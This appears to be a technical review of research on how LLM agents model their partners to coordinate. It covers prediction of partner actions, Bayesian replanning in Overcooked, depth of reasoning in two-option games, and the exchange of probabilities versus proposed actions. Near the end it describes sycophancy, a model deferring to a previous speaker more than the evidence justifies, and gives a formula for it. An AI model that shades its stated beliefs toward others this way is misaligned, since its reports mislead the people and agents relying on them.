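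The success rate of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 60.9% to 54.3% when agents shared only object knowledge, but rose to 62.3% when they could also see each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that objects seemed to appear or move for no reason, and that the model could not tell when its partner was already dealing with them. They suggest labelling each shared observation with its source, but did not test this.

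Seeing the partner mainly reduced wasted work. For DeepSeek, the share of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1%, and it fell for the other three models too. Part of this benefit might again come from shared observations, because the addition also passed on what the partner could see. But a further test with the two Llama models suggests that shared observations don't explain all of it. Even when both agents knew the position of every object at all times, they could still both go to fetch the same cup, and 86% to 94% of the wasted effort remained. Seeing the partner's actions still reduced it.

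Explicit prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was Llama 8B with shared object knowledge only, where the rate rose by less than the margin of error. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so a two-point difference in a single comparison is weak evidence, but chance would rarely produce 15 drops out of 16.

The predictions were often wrong. Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, predicted the right type of action at most about 56% of the time, even when naming what the partner was already doing counted as correct. When only the partner's next action counted, the best result was about 35%, and even agents that knew the position of every object stayed below 50%. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to handle the plates may leave them where they are. Two findings fit this explanation. Unnecessary rearrangements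 fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that agents were leaving tasks to each other. Predicting also lowered DeepSeek's success rate less when its predictions were more accurate. The rate dropped by 7.1 points when its robot agent's accuracy was 28%, and by 2.4 points when it was 49%. The Llama models showed no such pattern.

The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions, which might explain some of the drop in performance. The models could also write at most 250 tokens (word fragments) each time they planned, so reasoning about the partner may have left less room for reasoning about the task. The experiment shows that telling these models to predict their partner's actions made the team perform worse, but an agent with accurate predictions might still benefit.

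Szlatincsán and colleagues also counted how often agents mentioned their partner while reasoning. When agents weren't told to predict their partner's actions, the more successful models mentioned the partner more often, from about 10% of planning steps for Llama 8B's robot to 39% for DeepSeek's. The instruction to predict raised this to between 55% and 100%, but success fell. Frequent mentions of a partner are therefore poor evidence of good teamwork. The study tests only the prediction of actions, since the agents never had to say what their partner knew or believed.

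### Using a belief to decide when to change plans

An agent can also predict its partner correctly but act on the prediction too late. Agents in simulated worlds usually choose a skill, such as washing a plate, that takes many small steps. If the partner starts washing plates halfway through, an agent that notices may still finish its own plate before it plans again. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses its belief about the partner to decide when to stop its current skill.

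They tested it in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes together. The partners were 12 reinforcement-learning programs with different preferences, for instance for or against washing plates. The agent and its partner sent no messages. Ordinary software, not the language model, calculated the belief in these steps:

1. **Start from the partner's habits.** The program counts which skills the partner seems to have completed so far. It adds one to every count, so that no skill starts with a probability of zero, and converts the counts into probabilities.
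2. **Check for a contradiction.** It takes the skill it currently considers most likely and calculates how probable the partner's recent actions would be if that guess were right. A probability below 0.04 counts as a contradiction.
3. **Update the belief.** It recalculates the probability of every skill in light of those actions.
4. **Decide whether to interrupt.** The agent drops what it is doing only if there is a contradiction, its earlier guess had stayed the same for three updates, that guess had a probability of at least 65%, and at least six steps have passed since the last interruption.
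5. **Choose again.** The language model receives the new probabilities and picks a skill.

The update in step 3 follows Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\psi) \;\propto\; b_{t'}(\psi)\prod_{l=t'+1}^{t}\pi\big(a_l \mid \tau_l, \psi\big)$$

Here *ψ* is a skill, *b* with index *t′* is the belief before the latest stretch of actions, *a* is an action by the partner, *τ* is what the agent has observed, and *π* is the probability that someone carrying out the skill would take that action.

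Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner is washing plates and a 30% chance that it is cooking rice, and the partner then walks to the rice. If that step has a probability of 0.02 for someone washing plates and 0.5 for someone cooking rice, multiplying these by the agent's earlier beliefs gives 0.014 and 0.15. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a new belief of 9% for plates and 91% for rice. The 0.02 is also below the threshold, so the agent may interrupt its own work. The agent has to check the threshold before it updates its belief, because afterwards the belief favours rice and the partner's step no longer looks surprising.

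The agent can't observe its partner's *π* directly, so it uses its own way of carrying out each skill instead, and it could misread a partner with unusual habits.

Goel and colleagues compared their agent with ProAgent, which also infers its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a skill just because the partner has changed course. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill about equally well, with accuracies of 79% and 78%. The researchers also measured the "belief-action gap", which is how often an agent identifies its partner's skill correctly but still does something that doesn't complement it. The gap was 20% for the new agent and 41% for ProAgent. It directly measures the difference between literal and functional theory of mind, but it depends on the researchers' predefined table of which skills complement each other.

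The game score doesn't depend on that table. The researchers switched parts of the design off to see which ones raised it, and also tried an agent that simply interrupts itself on a timer. These are the average scores in the open kitchen with two of the three groups of partners:

| Design | Partners with preferences about plates | Partners with preferences about ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| No belief, no interruptions | 1,080 | 1,015 |
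| Belief in the prompt, no interruptions | 1,190 | 1,110 |
| Belief used only to interrupt | 1,405 | 1,325 |
| Belief in the prompt and used to interrupt | 1,533 | 1,420 |
| Belief in the prompt, interruptions on a timer | 1,490 | 1,395 |

Putting the belief in the prompt added about 100 points, and letting it interrupt the agent added over 300 more. The second gain is statistically clear in these two settings, but not in the other five analysed.

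An agent that replanned on a timer scored almost as well, so most of the improvement came from being able to abandon a plan midway. Using the belief to decide when to replan reduced the computation needed. With the first group of partners, the belief-based agent interrupted its plan and replanned twice per game, compared with 43 times for the timer agent and 119 times for an agent that used a second language model to judge when to replan. Extra computation can therefore substitute for a partner model here, but the timer agent still had the belief in its prompt, and nobody tested a timer agent without it.

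The benefit also depended on the partner and the kitchen. With partners who had preferences about cooking, the new agent scored 337 in the open kitchen, slightly below ProAgent's 388 and well below the timer's 515. In the Forced Coordination layout, where the players depend on each other much more closely, all language-model agents scored close to zero. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised some scores and lowered others. Reinforcement-learning programs trained for this game did better than the new agent in most settings, and Goel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the language model's choice of skills.

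### Teams that behave differently but succeed equally often

Thinking about others can change how a team works even if the team doesn't succeed more often. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a game in which each agent names a whole number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the sum jumps back and forth around the target. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

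Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups of agents. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do and how one's own actions might affect the group. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

Their behaviour did. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents, *X*, predict the group's error in the next round, *V*:

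$$I_3 = I\big((X_{i,t},\, X_{j,t},\, X_{k,t});\; V_{t+1}\big)$$

Mutual information, *I*, is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. After a correction for chance, *I₃* was around zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third, which told agents to think about others. Agents given the third prompt also settled more often into lasting roles, with some regularly guessing higher than others. The second and third groups both had personas, so the added instruction must account for the difference between them.

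A more orderly group could succeed more often. Riedl estimated that the instruction raised success slightly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). He didn't check whether the agents were right about each other, and they had so little information that they could hardly have known. The instruction may have worked by making them less likely to all react at once. In a repeat with other models, agents running on Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops, including some about what the other agents were thinking. Agents can also fail because they reason about each other to different depths, but none of these experiments varied that depth.

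Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, also found a change that did not show up in the score, this time with human partners. Sixty-eight people each made burgers in Overcooked with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Each person played with two versions of the agent, one with a theory-of-mind module and one without. Every 75 steps, the module read the game's history and wrote a short note about the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and how the agent should adapt. The researchers also varied whether both players, only one, or neither could send messages.

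The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but people felt that the agent understood them better, and they understood it better too. The design limited how much the module could raise the score. Both players could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did, so there was little hidden knowledge to infer. A game lasted 500 steps, which allowed for about six notes. Fixed rules controlled most of what the agent did, and the language model only adjusted those rules.

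Teams scored lower when both sides could send messages than in the other conditions. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need" followed by an item, and most found that communicating added to their workload while orders were running out. The agent's notes about the person also shaped the messages it wrote, but a partner model can't help much when people are too busy to read the messages. Agents that take turns don't face the same time pressure, so messaging may not hurt teams made up only of language models as it did in this kitchen.

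## Why do two agents that model each other sometimes fail to coordinate?

Two agents can each reason sensibly about the other and still get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Mu and colleagues trace such failures to the depth, or order, of the agents' reasoning. They paired agents of order 0, 1 and 2 and found that pairs did well when their orders differed by exactly one. Pairs with equal orders, or with orders 0 and 2, mostly failed. They call the successful pairs "aligned" and the others "misaligned", so even two agents that reason in the same way count as misaligned.

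### The two-option game by hand

The clearest case is a game from Mu and colleagues in which two agents each choose A or B. Each agent earns 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. In the simplest version, each agent sees only the last round. Mu and colleagues start every game from a round in which both agents made the same choice, because otherwise about half of all pairs would begin with different choices by luck and then keep them.

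Suppose both have just chosen A.

- An order-0 agent picks what goes well with its partner's last choice, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0. Such a partner would switch to B, so the order-1 agent stays with A.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1. Such a partner would stay with A, so the order-2 agent switches to B.

The same reasoning works from any starting point. If *x* is the agent's own last choice, *y* is its partner's, and a bar means "the other option", the three agents choose

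$$a^{(0)} = \bar{y}, \qquad a^{(1)} = x, \qquad a^{(2)} = \bar{y}$$

The order-2 agent therefore always makes the same choice as the order-0 agent, despite its extra reasoning. The result for each pair follows directly:

| Orders of the two agents | Choices after A and A | Points per agent over 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 0 and 2, or 2 and 2 | Both switch to B, then both back to A, and so on | 0 |
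| 1 and 1 | Both stay with A | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 2 and 1 | One switches to B, the other stays with A, and both then keep their choices | 75 |

Mu and colleagues measured exactly these scores, 0 and 75, in 30 runs of each pairing. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers vary little. Because the rules already fixed the outcome, the match mainly confirms that Llama followed the reasoning assigned to it.

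Working through the game also suggests a slightly different explanation from the one Mu and colleagues give. The pair needs one agent to switch while the other stays, and a difference of one order is only one way to get that. An order-3 agent would expect its partner to switch and would therefore stay, just like an order-1 agent. It would score 75 points with an order-0 partner, although their orders are three apart. Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2 and did not test this.

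### Grids and kitchens

The other tasks are less artificial. In two grid games, each agent must reach its own goal, and the agents cannot enter the same square or swap places. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must step away from its goal to let the other pass. In the Overcooked task, two agents cook and deliver an onion soup. Mu and colleagues also ran a version of the two-option game in which agents see how often their partner has chosen each option.

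| Task | Orders one apart | Orders equal or two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, last choice visible (points, higher is better) | 75 | 0 |
| Two options, past choices counted (points, higher is better) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

A failed run counts as the full 30 steps, so an average of 30 means the pair never finished. Counting past choices helped some mismatched pairs a little. When both agents keep alternating, their counts for A and B become nearly equal, so neither agent has a clear reason to prefer one, and a random choice occasionally separates them. Two order-1 agents still scored nothing because they never moved.

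These are large differences, but the tasks give the agents little other information to coordinate with. Mu and colleagues rearranged the equipment in the Overcooked kitchen symmetrically, which made it harder for the agents to settle who should do what. In an ordinary kitchen, the agent standing closer to the onions would have an obvious reason to fetch them.

### An agent that estimates its partner's depth

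An agent that doesn't know its partner's order could try to learn it. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that repeats four steps:

1. It simulates three possible partners, of order 0, 1 and 2, and notes what each would do now.
2. It adopts one of the three predictions, based on how often each has been right.
3. It chooses the action that fits best with that prediction.
4. It observes what the partner really does and records an error for every simulated partner that was wrong.

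They tried two standard algorithms for step 2. Follow-the-Leader trusts the simulated partner with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives each one a weight *w*, initially 1, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights:

$$P^{(k)} = \frac{w^{(k)}}{\sum_m w^{(m)}}, \qquad w^{(k)} \leftarrow w^{(k)} e^{-\ell^{(k)}}$$

Here *ℓ* is 1 after a wrong prediction and 0 after a correct one, so each error cuts the weight to about 37% of its previous value. Suppose the real partner is order 1 and both agents have just chosen A. The simulated partners of order 0 and 2 predict that the real partner will switch, and the simulated partner of order 1 predicts that it will stay. The partner stays, and Hedge now picks the order-1 prediction with probability 58% and each of the others with probability 21%.

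Both versions worked well with partners of a fixed order. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points with partners of order 0 and 2, and 70 with partners of order 1. The 5-point difference is one lost round, as expected if the agent relies on the order-0 prediction until it has evidence against it.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. Their first rounds show why, if both start by trusting the order-0 prediction:

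- Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A.
- Each has now seen the other stay. The order-1 prediction has the fewest errors, so each expects the other to stay again, and both switch to B.
- All three predictions now have one error. Both agents return to the order-0 prediction, and both stay with B.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents receive mirror-image evidence and process it by the same fixed rule, so they change their minds at the same time. Two Hedge agents can draw different predictions from the same weights, which gives them a 44% chance of making different choices in the first round. Once their choices differ, all three simulated partners predict that the other agent will repeat its choice, so neither agent has a reason to switch. Pairs of Hedge agents averaged 68.17 points, which corresponds to about 1.4 lost rounds per game. In the grids, they needed 7.6 and 8.6 steps, while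 pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents needed 20.9 and 27.2. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps.

The adaptive agent learns which simulated partner predicts best, but the real partner may reason differently. In the two-option game, the agent cannot tell order 0 from order 2. Mu and colleagues also paired different kinds of agents in Overcooked. The two adaptive versions took 48.1 and 49.2 steps on average, compared with 56.0 for the best agent with a fixed order. A reinforcement-learning program that doesn't estimate its partner's depth of reasoning took 49.1.

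### When a third option is available

Mu and colleagues tested the limits of their explanation with a three-option game. The agents still earn points only when they choose differently, but each agent now has two good replies to any choice the other makes. The researchers also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the agents' choices more random. The table shows the points earned when agents saw only the last round. It gives two scores where the agents could be listed in either order.

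| Orders of the two agents | Points out of 75 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 73.5 and 74.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 46.5 and 61.0 |
| 0 and 2 | 64.2 and 66.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 40.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 54.3 |
| 2 and 2 | 58.8 |

Two agents choosing at random would differ two thirds of the time and average 50 points. One "aligned" pairing scored 46.5, below chance and well below the "misaligned" pairing of orders 0 and 2. The results are noisy. Swapping the agents' positions should make no difference in this game, but it changed the 1-and-2 pair's score by 14.5 points. Even so, the rule that orders should be one apart no longer distinguishes good pairs from bad ones.

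A likely reason is that predicting a partner's choice can leave an agent with more than one suitable reply. If an order-1 agent expects its partner to choose B, it can reply with A or C, and an order-2 agent has to guess which. Mu and colleagues conclude that the depth of reasoning about a partner matters most when few joint actions are good and the agents choose rationally. But they changed the number of options and the temperature together, so it is unclear from the scores which change weakened the effect. All of these experiments with language models used only Llama 3.3 70B.

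### Thinking too much about a partner

An earlier experiment suggested that deeper reasoning is itself a problem. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had four engineers and a project manager, who reasoned at order 1 or order 2, write programs together over five rounds. They reported that the order-1 manager was more cooperative and suggested that the order-2 manager overthought and anticipated conflicts.

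They measured cooperation as the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly, so a manager could score well without helping anyone. The order-1 manager scored higher in 14 of 20 comparisons across five models, two sets of programming tasks, and the first and last rounds. The order-2 manager scored higher in four, and two were tied. Most of the evidence for order 1's advantage comes from one set of tasks. On the other set, the order-1 manager led with only one of the five models in the last round.

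Shao and colleagues also give an example from a debate on the death penalty. An order-1 debater planned to complement its teammates' arguments, while an order-2 debater expected its teammates to develop its earlier points and decided to raise new issues. They call the second plan "overthinking", but leaving a point to teammates and raising new issues can be good teamwork.

The order-2 manager did better when Shao and colleagues added a procedure that matched it with engineers whose actions it had predicted well. The team's programs then passed 90.0% of tests on one set of tasks, compared with 87.2% with an order-1 manager. The order-2 manager's original disadvantage may therefore have come from a poor fit with its engineers. If the engineers did not reason about the manager, an order-1 manager was right to assume so, and an order-2 manager overestimated their reasoning. This would agree with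 Mu and colleagues' explanation, but Shao and colleagues did not measure how deeply the engineers reasoned.

Other experiments contain more direct signs of over-reasoning. In one task in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), the options are 1987, 1988, 1989 and 2000, and 2000 is an obvious shared choice because it is the odd one out. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often passed over 2000 and looked for the year in which a football club had won the league. In Riedl's number-guessing game, the Qwen3 agents that got stuck in loops had recognised that they couldn't know whether others were changing their guesses. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

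An agent can also reason to a different depth than intended. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had models write out their reasoning about an opponent one level at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally worked out each reply correctly but wrote a chain with the wrong number of levels. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem because their software built the chain, calling a separate simulated agent for each level. An agent that is only told to "think two steps ahead" may reason through more or fewer steps.

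### Identical partners in newer tests

Teams often consist of several copies of one model, so the agents usually model each other at equal depth. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two agents that cannot communicate must clear eight targets in ten steps. Some targets need exactly one agent, so the two must split up, while others need both at once. Yuan and colleagues compared agents that predict their partner's next target with agents that choose the most useful action, all running on Qwen3.5-35B.

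| Pair | Success when agents must split up | Success when agents must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither predicts | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Both predict | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| One predicts | 74.0% or 97.3% | 94.7% or 88.7% |

The two figures in the last row depend on which agent had which role. An agent that doesn't predict resembles Mu and colleagues' order 0 agent, and one that does resembles their order 1 agent. On this reading, the mixed pairs support their finding with a newer model and a different task, although Yuan and colleagues did not set out to test it. Mixed pairs did at least as well as equal pairs when the agents had to split up, but two agents that made no predictions did best when they had to meet.

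The agents predicted their partners' moves correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. Seeing the partner's earlier moves did not improve accuracy when they had to split up. An agent predicting what a copy of itself will do settles on its own first choice, but the copy avoids that choice because it has made the same prediction.

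Randomness can separate identical agents, as it did for Hedge, but not reliably. If two agents pick from eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight. The chance that they clear all eight in the minimum four steps is at most

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.27$$

Yuan and colleagues solve this problem by giving the agents different labels and instructions for using them. Each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, puts the targets in order, and takes the share assigned to its label. With the temperature at zero, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of the tasks that required them to split up. The labels "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. The labels did not help agents that lacked instructions for dividing the work.

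Some current models can break the tie in a single round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was running the same model and had them play without exchanging messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated play in nearly every type of two-player game. Several small open models did well when the players had to match, but came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose differently.

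Other frontier models did badly in a signalling game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Because they have never agreed on what the light means, removing the wall is the best choice. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 considered it natural that "on" meant dog.

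Hayler and colleagues then told each agent that its partner was a copy of itself. Coordination got worse, even though a copy might be expected to find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 went from paying to remove the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. It switched the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from it. More reasoning effort made some models pay less often and others, including Claude Opus 5, more often. The agents were too sure how a partner would read a signal, and reasoning to another depth wouldn't necessarily correct that.

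### Would one announcement be enough?

Mu and colleagues' agents could not talk to each other. Suppose that, after both have chosen A, one of them writes "I will stay with A" and the other reads this before choosing. The reader can then pick B without estimating the sender's depth, and both score immediately. This is an inference from the rules of the game, and it assumes that the sender keeps to its plan and the reader believes the message. Like the labels "Leader" and "Follower", the message would make two identical agents different.

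The problem can return if both agents announce a plan at the same moment. Two order-0 agents would both write "I will switch to B", and each would then have to guess whether the other will change its plan after reading the message. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, the economists Ellingsen and Östling (2010) analysed all symmetric games with two options and two players who reason to a limited depth. Messages from one player never made coordination on an equilibrium less likely, though they sometimes lowered average payoffs. Letting both players send messages improved payoffs further in some games and did harm in others.

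Experiments with language models have mostly let both agents speak. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in repeated games. Without messages, many pairs alternated in step, much like two order-0 agents. When both agents wrote one non-binding sentence before each round, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. The messages mainly led both agents to settle on option A, which scored well in these games but would score nothing in a game that rewards agents for choosing differently.

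In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), messages made coordination worse between two agents playing Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4o agents gradually learned to match over ten rounds without messages, but improved much less when both sent a message before every round. The results varied widely between languages and settings, and many of the agents had instructions to be selfish. Selfish agents may use their messages to push for their own favourite. Agents that share a score, as in Mu and colleagues' game, have no reason to do this.

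## What can a stated belief tell a partner that a proposed action cannot?

The message "I will stay with A" works when both agents see the same situation and only need to avoid making the same choice. It helps much less when each agent has seen something different and the team must work out which action is correct. In that case, two agents can propose the same action for different reasons, and one may be certain while the other is nearly guessing.

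Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two digits, each 0 or 1. Alice sees the first digit and Bob sees the second. Action 1 is correct unless both digits are 0. Suppose "00" comes up 22% of the time and each of the other three combinations 26% of the time. If Alice sees a 1, action 1 is certain to be correct. If she sees a 0, it is still 54% likely to be correct. She proposes action 1 either way, so Bob learns nothing about her digit, and she learns nothing about his from his proposal. The team always picks action 1 and is right 78% of the time. If Alice instead states the probability that action 1 is correct, Bob can infer that she saw a 1 if she says "100%" and a 0 if she says "54%". He then knows both digits and always chooses correctly.

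### Pooling knowledge by exchanging opinions

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann studied this kind of exchange between two people who start from the same assumptions and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. He proved that if each knows the other's probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains that a different opinion is itself information, so each person should revise their belief after hearing one.

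Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe an expert on economic history and an expert on current monetary policy who want to forecast unemployment. Telling each other everything they know would take years, but they can instead take turns stating their current estimate and revising it after hearing the other's. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to get within ε of each other with high probability, however much they know.

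The experts may still agree on a poor estimate, because some pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement does imply accuracy when the experts' evidence is "substitutable", which roughly means that each expert's evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other's. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, found a looser condition that doesn't require perfectly rational experts. The condition is that whenever the combined evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party can beat that guess alone. Two parties who exchange only predictions can then predict as well as the best model in a chosen class that sees all the evidence.

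### A conversation in three numbers

Shi and colleagues wanted a task in which new evidence makes sense only in light of earlier evidence, as in many problems that take several steps to solve. Their "chained-parity" task has *K* hidden bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the first, third, fifth and so on, and Bob sees the rest. The parity *S* is the product of the bits up to a given point, and the parities determine how likely it is that action 1 is correct:

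$$S_j = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_j, \qquad p^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j S_j$$

The weights *α* are positive and sum to less than one half. Someone who sees every bit still knows only the probability *p*\*, so their best choice is the likelier of actions 1 and 0. Bob learns nothing from his first bit alone, because the second parity also depends on Alice's first bit.

The agents take turns sending either their probability that action 1 is correct or, in the action-only version, just the likelier action. The first theorem of Shi and colleagues is that ideal speakers who state probabilities add one parity per round:

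$$p_k = p_{k-1} + \alpha_k S_k$$

After *K* rounds they reach *p*\*, as if one agent had seen all the bits. This works only if different sequences of parities never add up to the same number, so that a listener can work out the parities from a probability. The first weight must also be above zero, or Alice's first report would always be 50% and Bob would learn nothing from it.

For example, take three bits, +1, −1 and +1, with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The parities are +1, −1 and −1.

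| Round | What the speaker works out | Stated probability of action 1 | Message if only actions are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Alice | Her first bit is +1 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | "Action 1" |
| 2, Bob | 0.70 means that Alice's first bit is +1. His own is −1, so the second parity is −1 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | "Action 1" |
| 3, Alice | 0.55 means that Bob's bit is −1. Her second bit is +1, so the third parity is −1 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | "Action 1" |

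When the agents state their probabilities, those probabilities end below one half, so the team switches to action 0. With action-only messages, Bob also reaches 0.55 in round 2, because he can infer Alice's first bit from her proposal of action 1. But if his own bit had been +1, he would have reached 0.85. Both values are above one half, so he would propose action 1 with either bit. Alice learns nothing from his proposal, so she stays at 0.70 and repeats her first choice.

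The second theorem is that this happens whenever the first weight is larger than the second. Every later action message then repeats the first, however long the conversation lasts. If the second weight were larger, Bob's proposal would depend on his bit and so reveal it to Alice.

### Why the action-only team errs in a quarter of cases

With these three weights, the action-only team picks the less likely action in exactly a quarter of cases. When Alice's first bit is +1, the other two bits can take four equally likely combinations:

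| Bob's bit | Alice's second bit | Probability of action 1, given all three bits | Better action | Action-only team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third terms together outweigh the first only in the last combination. If Alice's first bit is −1, the table is the same with the two actions swapped.

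These mistakes reduce accuracy only slightly in this example, because in the last row the better action is correct 55% of the time and the other 45%. Averaged over all the cases, the team that states probabilities chooses correctly 72.5% of the time and the action-only team 70%. The theorem shows that action-only messages can lose information permanently, but how much that matters depends on how close the actions are in their chance of being correct.

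Both teams also agree, the action-only team from its first message on. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* that agents who agree this early can lose far more in other games. They construct games in which both agents immediately favour the same action but earn very little. If the best possible conversation needs ten bits, the pair may earn only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer who stops a discussion as soon as the agents propose the same action may therefore stop it too early.

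Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a 30-bit version. Over five rounds, the networks that exchanged probabilities matched the theoretical best, while those that exchanged actions stopped improving, as the theorem predicts.

### When a partner can take the numbers at face value

Alice can work out Bob's bit from "0.55" only because Bob's numbers mean what they should. In symbols, a speaker is calibrated if, for every action *a*,

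$$\Pr\big(a^{\star} = a \mid \hat{p}_k\big) = \hat{p}_k(a)$$

Here *a*\* is the correct action and *p̂* is the speaker's report in round *k*. A conversation needs a stricter condition, because the listener knows what was said before. Suppose Bob says "60%" in 100 cases and the action is correct in 60 of them, so he is calibrated. In half of these cases Alice had just said "80%", and the action was correct in 45 of 50. In the other half she had said "40%", and it was correct in 15 of 50. Anyone who heard both numbers could estimate the probability better than Bob did, so he failed to use the information in Alice's report.

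Conversation calibration rules this out. Bob's probabilities must be right for each possible previous report by Alice:

$$\Pr\big(a^{\star} = a \mid \hat{p}_k,\, \hat{p}_{k-1}\big) = \hat{p}_k(a)$$

The condition comes from *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024). It is weaker than perfect rationality, so a real doctor or computer model might satisfy it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with correct starting assumptions meets it, but others need to account correctly for only the two most recent reports, which is much easier than accounting for the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues proved that two conversation-calibrated parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ of their conversations.

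They also proved a faster guarantee, 1/(εδ) rounds, for parties who name only their preferred actions and meet a similar condition. But agreement then means only that each considers the other's action about as good as its own.

### Overconfidence and deference

Language models' reports can go wrong in at least two ways. A model may state probabilities that are too extreme, or it may move towards whatever the previous speaker said, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Shi and colleagues describe both with one formula:

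$$\hat{p}_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,\big(p_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \lambda\,\big(p_{k-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The speaker's proper belief is *p*ₖ, and the previous speaker's report is *p*ₖ₋₁. A *c* above 1 means overconfidence, and a *c* below 1 means underconfidence. A positive *λ* means the speaker defers to the previous report more than the evidence justifies.

In the three-bit example, Bob should say 0.55 after Alice's 0.70. Suppose he slightly understates his own view (*c* = 0.8) and leans heavily on hers (*λ* = 1). He then says 0.74:

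$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

Alice knows that a well-calibrated Bob could only say 0.55 or 0.85. If she assumes he meant 0.85, which is closer to what he said, she concludes that his bit is +1. She then works out the third parity from this wrong bit and ends at 0.95 instead of the correct 0.45. Overconfidence alone would not mislead her in this round, because with *c* = 1.4 and no deference, Bob would say 0.57, which is still closer to 0.55.

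The information is still there, because someone who knows Bob's habits and has heard both reports can solve the formula for his proper belief:

$$p_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{c}\Big[\big(\hat{p}_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) - \lambda\,\big(p_{k-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

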